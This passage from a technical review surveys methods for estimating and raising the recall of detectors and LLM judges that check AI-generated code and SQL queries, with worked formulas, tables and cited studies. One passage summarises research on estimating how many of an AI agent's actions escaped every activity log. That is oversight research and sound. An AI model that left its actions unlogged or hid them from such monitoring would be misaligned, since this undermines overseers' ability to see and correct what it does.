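*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study from a company that sells a code scanner, shows an example of this specialization. Of the problems the scanner reported, Claude Opus 4.6 found every SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, but no cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious site makes a user's browser send an unwanted request. The scanner's recall is 100% in this comparison only because its own findings define the list of known problems.

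### How well capture–recapture has worked

Researchers introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992, treating each human inspector as a separate catch. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) concluded in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. They proposed adjusting the estimate by a factor based on past experience.

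Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) compared several versions of capture-recapture in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough, and they substantially underestimated the number of errors. This suggests that a team with only two detectors may also underestimate how many errors it misses.

Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) found in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations recommended a version of capture-recapture that allows for some faults being easier to find than others. They also called for more experience of using the method in practice.

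There is still little evidence on language models. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites one study that used the method to estimate how complete an AI security audit was. Another study used language-model judges to count labelling errors, and its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a raw count.

Theodoro's experiments show how the method can fail, although they were not about code errors. Theodoro estimated how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log, then compared the estimates with the true number. The main test combined two activity logs with a separate record of what the agent had changed by the end. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding another 23 runs that had data problems. With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

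In a simulation, the logs lost about a fifth more of the actions that the final record could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the detectors are independent. Combining detectors that work very differently, such as a language model and a test suite, makes sense, but even they may miss the same misunderstandings of the user's request.

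### Correcting a judge's counts

An LLM judge can check far more outputs than people can, but its raw error count is too high when false alarms outnumber misses and too low when misses outnumber false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. People label a small set of outputs, which provides estimates of the judge's recall r and false-alarm rate f. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the judge will flag a share:

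q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the corrected error rate:

p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose a judge flags 1,800 of 10,000 queries, or 18%. In a labelled set of 100 wrong and 100 correct queries, it flags 60 of the wrong ones and 5 of the correct ones:

p = (0.18 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 23.6%

About 2,364 queries are therefore wrong. The judge caught 60% of them, or 1,418, and missed about 945. The judge's other 382 flags are false alarms.

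Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval of about 15% to 30% for the true error rate. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels, so running the judge on more queries would hardly narrow it. In one of their examples, an interval less than 10 percentage points wide requires about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

The labelled set must include wrong outputs that the judge did not flag. If people label only flagged outputs, the judge's apparent recall will be 100%, and the correction will not account for any misses.

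### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's error rate and adds the difference between the human and judge results on a random labelled sample:

p = q + (share wrong according to people − share flagged by the judge)

Suppose people label a random sample of 400 of the 10,000 queries. They find that 24% are wrong, while the judge flags 19% of the same queries. The estimated error rate is 18% + (24% − 19%) = 23%.

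*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when samples are large. The table applies the paper's formulas to the invented judge, with 400 random labels and a true error rate of 23.6%.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 percentage points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.6 percentage points |
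| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 percentage points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | ±3.3 percentage points |

The tuned version gives less weight to a judge that agrees less closely with people. Even this version improves only modestly on human labels alone, because the judge misses 40% of the errors. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when the labelled set and the outputs under study have different shares of errors, as long as the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are the same for both. Prediction-powered inference can give a biased result in that case.

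### Reusing labels for a new generator

A judge's recall often changes with the generator. In the invented comparison of an older and a newer generator, the detector's recall fell from 60% to 40%, with a false-alarm rate of 5% for both. The newer generator got 10% of its outputs wrong, so the detector would flag 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 8.5% of them. If the team reused the older recall figure, it would calculate:

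p = (0.085 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 6.4%

The team would undercount the newer generator's errors by more than a third and overestimate how much the generator had improved.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe example with biology exam questions. For one judge, recall minus the false-alarm rate was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. The correction divides by this value, so a small one greatly magnifies any mistake. Using one set of labels for both models made the better model appear worse, with high confidence.

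Fiedler recommends calculating the difference separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before using the same labels for several models. For generated code, this means labelling new outputs whenever the generator changes substantially.

### Waiting for failures

Some missed errors are discovered later, when a program crashes, a user complains or a developer fixes a bug. A team can trace each failure back to the generated code and check whether the detector flagged that code.

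Recall calculated this way usually falls over time. Suppose a detector found 60 bugs in January's code. By April, users have reported 15 that it missed, so recall appears to be 60 ÷ 75, or 80%. By the following January, they have reported 40, and the figure is 60%. If another 40 bugs are never reported, the true recall is 43%. To compare months fairly, a team should allow the same amount of time for bugs to appear in each month's code, for example by counting only failures in the first 90 days.

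Counting later failures is a particularly poor way to estimate semantic errors. A crash is obvious, but a user who gets a plausible number from a wrong query may never question it. The count can also be too high, because a later "fix" may reflect a change in what users want rather than a mistake in the original code.

Errors can survive for years even in data that many people use. In one Spider database, Sabadosh and Kotsovsky found a space before every airport code in the flights table, so none of the 1,200 flights matched an airport. As a result, 50 of the development set's gold queries returned empty or incorrect results. Spider dates from 2018, and the copy they downloaded in January 2025 still had the fault.

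### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Likely error in the number of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged outputs | Usually several hundred human checks, more if errors are rare | Reviewers can recognize errors | Imprecise if the sample contains few errors |
| Capture–recapture | A second detector and checks of both sets of flags | The detectors miss errors independently | Usually too low |
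| Corrected judge counts | A few hundred human labels and many judge verdicts | The judge performs equally well on the labelled and new outputs | Too low or too high; too low if new errors are harder to find |
| Later failures | Little extra checking, but a wait of months or years | People notice failures and trace them to their source | Usually too low, especially for recent code |

A random sample is the best choice for most teams that have the resources to check it. Corrected judge counts can make the estimate somewhat more precise if the team already runs a judge on every output. Later failures are most useful for setting a minimum on the number of missed errors, since each confirmed failure in unflagged code is a miss.

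Capture–recapture takes little extra work for a team that already has two detectors, but a low estimate alone does not show that few errors remain. If the estimate from two detectors is only 20 remaining errors and the estimate from a random sample is 480, both detectors are most likely missing the same errors.

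## What raises recall, and what does it cost?

Designers can raise recall by combining detectors, training a detector on realistic mistakes, or giving it more information and computation. Some of these methods make a detector better at telling wrong code from correct code. Others mostly make it flag more code, so it catches more errors but also rejects more correct code.

A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so higher recall alone doesn't make a detector better. The fairest test compares how many errors methods catch at the same false-alarm rate. If recall rises but the AUC stays the same, the detector is only flagging more code.

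### Three ways to check a query

Alrashed and colleagues compared three verifiers for text-to-SQL, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Direct critique is the simplest. The model receives the question, the database schema and the query, and judges whether the query is correct.

In round-trip critique, the model first translates the query back into a question. It doesn't see the original question, because that might lead it to describe what the query was meant to do instead of what it does. A second call compares the two questions and scores the match from 1 to 5, and the verifier rejects the query if the score is below 4. If the query left out a condition, the translated question should lack it too.

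Synthetic execution works like a software test. The model generates a plausible answer to the question, then a small database for which that answer would be right. The verifier runs the query on this database and rejects it if the result differs from that answer. For the Jesenik question, the model might generate the answer 2 and a few clients, two of them women in Jesenik. A query that searched for "Female" instead of "F" would return 0 and fail. The generated data can also include cases that the real data may lack, such as duplicates and missing values.

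The table shows results for each verifier and for three ways of combining the verifiers. Precision is calculated for a set of queries in which 27% are wrong, as in the researchers' test of a complete system. Times are calculated for running the verifiers one after another.

| Flag the query if | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique rejects it | 22.5% | 6.2% | 57% | 1 | 8 s |
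| Round-trip critique rejects it | 34.2% | 15.8% | 44% | 2 | 41 s |
| Synthetic execution rejects it | 40.5% | 16.9% | 47% | 2 | 51 s |
| Round-trip or synthetic execution rejects it | 59.8% | 30.5% | 42% | 4 | 93 s |
| Any of the three rejects it | 63.6% | 32.6% | 42% | 5 | 101 s |
| All three reject it | 8.6% | 1.2% | 73% | 5 | 101 s |

If a query must pass all three checks, the system catches 64% of errors, almost three times as many as direct critique alone. But it also rejects about a third of the correct queries.

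### Do the verifiers miss the same errors?

If two verifiers miss errors independently, the chance that both miss an error is the product of their miss rates. Round-trip critique misses 65.8% of errors and synthetic execution misses 59.5%:

0.658 × 0.595 = 0.392

Together they missed 40.2%, so they are close to independent. Direct critique misses 77.5%, and adding it should lower the joint miss rate further:

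0.658 × 0.595 × 0.775 = 0.303

The observed rate was 36.4%. Direct critique catches 22.5% of all errors, but only about 9% of those that the other two miss. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains the extreme case, in which detectors with the same blind spots together miss nearly as many errors as either one does alone.

The single and combined rates seem to come from slightly different sets of queries, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap for all three verifiers is probably real. When calculated from the study's results on withheld answers, the predicted rate is 30% and the observed rate is 37%.

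Combining the three verifiers may not be a real gain, even with nearly independent misses, because their false alarms add up too. Suppose direct critique gave each query a score, and the scores of correct and wrong queries followed bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flagged 32.6% of correct queries would then catch about 63% of errors, almost the same share as the three verifiers catch together. By this rough comparison, most of the extra recall comes from flagging more queries.

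However, the combination may be better than it looks, because the faulty gold queries described earlier made synthetic execution seem much less accurate than it was.

### Adding a second model

The evidence of a real gain is better for combining judges made by different companies. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each estimate the probability that queries written by GPT-4o-mini for 800 BIRD questions were correct. The judges' AUCs were 77.0% and 77.6%, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.43. Combining the scores raised the AUC to 82.2%. If the scores followed bell curves, recall at a false-alarm rate of 10% would rise from about 41% for GPT-4o alone to 51% for the pair.

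Adding another signal doesn't always help. Richardson also combined GPT-4o's score with a measure of how often GPT-4o-mini produced the same query when asked repeatedly. The AUC fell slightly, to 75.4%.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of which were code. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may be due only to GPT-5.4's ability. The records of Claude's reviews lack the raw output, and Song excluded one set of Claude's self-reviews because its origin was uncertain.

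Pooling every flag from two models can make the result worse. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone had an F1 score of 36.5%. Adding all of a second model's findings lowered the score to between 30.4% and 33.3%, because the second model raised new false alarms but found few new bugs.

Some systems use a model to merge several reviews into one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study of 1,000 pull requests in which this raised F1 by up to 43.67%. In the paper's own experiments, pooling repeated readings of the same code gave diminishing returns. Merging can remove false alarms, but it may also remove real errors. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both precision and how often the removed findings were real errors.

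### Merging signals without correct labels

SQLENS, Gong and colleagues' detector, combines 14 fallible signals. It uses weak supervision to estimate each signal's reliability from how often the signals agree, rather than measuring it on a large set of labelled queries.

If three signals judge every query, make mistakes independently, and are each right more often than not, their accuracies can be calculated from how often they agree, without knowing which queries are correct. In an invented example, signals A and B agree on 74% of queries, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. With these accuracies, A and B would both be right on 72% of queries and both wrong on 2%, which gives 74% agreement.

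In SQLENS, a signal votes "wrong" if it finds a problem and otherwise does not vote. Three extra rules can vote "correct". One does so when no signal finds a problem, another when no database signal does, and the third when no language-model signal does. A statistical model then estimates how accurate the signals and rules are and how much their mistakes overlap, and gives each query a probability of being wrong. These probabilities are the training labels for the final classifier.

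Gong and colleagues also trained a supervised version on the true labels:

| System that produced the queries | SQLENS: precision / recall | Supervised: precision / recall | SQLENS: AUC | Supervised: AUC | Claude's confidence: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58% / 49% | 72% / 32% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 64.2% |
| DIN-SQL | 82% / 76% | 86% / 74% | 81.5% | 83.6% | 73.0% |
| MAC-SQL | 63% / 45% | 66% / 38% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 64.6% |
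| CHESS | 53% / 45% | 72% / 23% | 63.3% | 63.0% | 64.2% |

SQLENS had higher recall than the supervised version in every case, but lower precision. Its AUC was similar or lower, so its higher recall comes from flagging more queries.

The last column compares SQLENS with asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet how confident it is. SQLENS was clearly better only for DIN-SQL, whose errors often produced abnormal results. For the other three systems, Claude's confidence ranked queries about as well as SQLENS did, so raising the confidence threshold might have achieved much of the same increase in recall without SQLENS.

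### Training a detector on realistic mistakes

ErrorLLM shows a real gain more clearly. On GPT-4o's BIRD queries, it flagged two and a half times as many wrong queries as self-correction did, but about the same number of correct ones.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Hong and colleagues added 12 tokens to CodeS-7B, a small model for writing SQL. Each stands for one type of error, such as a missing table, and another token means "no error". The model can output only these tokens when it examines a query. To give each new token a useful starting meaning, they averaged the model's internal representations of related words, such as "extra" and "redundant" for an unnecessary table.

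The training examples came from two sources. The researchers used rules to add a known type of error to correct queries, then ran each altered query to confirm that its result had changed. They also used wrong queries that a model had written. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared each of these with the gold query, named the error types and wrote a corrected version. The researchers kept its labels only if the correction returned the right result.

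Training on the models' own mistakes helped the detector far more than training on rule-made errors. Its F1 score fell from 78.1% to 67.6% without the model-made errors, but only to 76.4% without the rule-made ones. Simple planted errors seem to prepare a detector poorly for real ones, which fits the earlier finding that planted errors are easier to detect.

Training requires gold queries and a list of error types, and the list limits what the detector can report. On NL2SQL-BUGs, ErrorLLM never correctly named an error in a subquery or an operator because its list has no token for either category.

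A trained detector may also work less well on new databases. Richardson trained several on 6,400 labelled queries. Their AUCs were 77% to 80% on databases from training but 66% to 67% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 71% for GPT-4o without special training. Larger models and more varied training data did not close the gap. ErrorLLM may transfer better, since it was trained on BIRD but repairs guided by its flags also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Spider from 75.4% to 86.9%.

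### Access to the repository and running code

A code reviewer that sees only the changed lines may lack the information it needs. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved the results again.

Access to the repository and the ability to run code are not enough on their own. All the reviewers in Yang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark had both, but running code accounted for only 8% of their steps. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps, which helped it find a few bugs that other models missed. In one task, it installed development software and built a small test to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program.

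Most misses happened after the reviewer had opened the right file. Across the six strongest models, reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Finding some bugs required knowledge of other parts of the project or of an outside library. In other cases, reviewers relied on misleading text. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description described it as working as intended.

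### More computation and broader prompts

Extra computation mainly reduced false alarms in Trębacz and colleagues' replay test. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, from the lowest to the highest setting increased recall from about 36% to 57%, but it also increased the cost 23-fold.

Yang and colleagues also tried several ways to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's recall. The table gives averages for bugs found before and after the code was merged. The fourth column shows the minimum share of comments that matched the known bug, but the other comments are not necessarily false alarms.

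| Method | Recall in first five comments | Comments per review | Comments matching the known bug | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 57.3% | 3.1 | 19% | $1.77 |
| Prompt for comprehensive findings | 62.7% | 4.6 | 14% | $1.59 |
| A second agent improves the review | 59.6% | 3.6 | 17% | $3.62 |
| Three reviews by the same model, merged | 60.8% | 3.9 | 17% | $6.31 |
| Five reviews by the same model, merged | 62.0% | 4.1 | 16% | $9.77 |
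| Three reviews by different models, merged | 59.8% | 3.4 | 18% | $6.24 |

The prompt for comprehensive findings raised recall the most and cost slightly less than the standard prompt. But the gain seems to come mostly from making more comments. The prompt added 1.5 comments per review, and only about one in 22 of the extra comments identified another known bug. If each review were limited to its first comment, the prompt would raise recall by only about one percentage point.

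Merging reviews by three different models raised recall less, but the share of comments that matched the known bug hardly changed. This is closer to a real gain, although it cost three and a half times as much as a single review.

A prompt that helps one model may not help a newer one. With the comprehensive prompt, Claude Opus 5 wrote about 10 comments per review instead of 6.3, but its recall in the first five comments stayed at about 71% to 72%. Jin and Chen found that more elaborate prompts can also just make a judge stricter.

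### Declining to answer

A text-to-SQL system can abstain, which means withholding a flagged query and telling the user that it has no reliable answer. Abstaining can make a false alarm less harmful, because the user loses an answer but can rephrase the question. It doesn't make the detector better at recognizing errors.

To compare systems that abstain, Alrashed and colleagues use a score from TrustSQL, an earlier benchmark:

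score = (correct answers − X × wrong answers) ÷ all questions

X is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. A withheld answer counts as zero.

| Verifiers that must accept the query | Questions answered | Accuracy of answers | Score if X = 1 | Score if X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.0% | 0.459 | 0.189 |
| Direct critique | 89.5% | 76.4% | 0.473 | 0.262 |
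| Synthetic execution and direct critique | 67.5% | 81.1% | 0.420 | 0.292 |
| All three | 59.2% | 83.1% | 0.392 | 0.292 |

Using all three verifiers prevents about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions but also withholds 24 correct ones. This is better than answering everything if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If it does twice as much (X = 2), using only synthetic execution and direct critique works just as well as using all three, and takes three model calls instead of five.

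Even a perfect detector has to withhold a minimum number of answers. If a share μ of answers is wrong and users will tolerate an error rate of α, the smallest share it can withhold is:

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

If 18% of queries are wrong, a perfect detector would need to withhold about 14% of all queries to bring the error rate down to 5%. Real detectors withhold far more. In Richardson's study, 54.9% of the queries were wrong. The combined judges let through 27% of queries, and 24% of those were wrong. A perfect detector could have let through about 59% at the same error rate.

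Some systems decline to answer before they write a query. *Never the Number* (2026) describes one that stops if it cannot match the question to the database. It doesn't need to estimate whether a finished query is correct, but it answers fewer questions. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) describes a system that monitors an agent as it works and predicts whether the agent will reach a correct answer. The system can then stop the agent early or withhold the result.

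Other methods offer a statistical guarantee. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* tested a system that writes 50 queries for each question, groups those that return the same result and answers with a query from the largest group. The system uses the size of that group as its measure of confidence. Researchers use questions with known answers to choose how large the group must be for the system to answer, so that on average no more than 10% of all questions should receive a wrong answer.

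When two SQL experts judged the answers from two models, the actual rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. The threshold had been set using results from a single benchmark database, which sometimes counted wrong queries as correct. The guarantee therefore limited mismatches with the benchmark's results, but not the errors the experts found.
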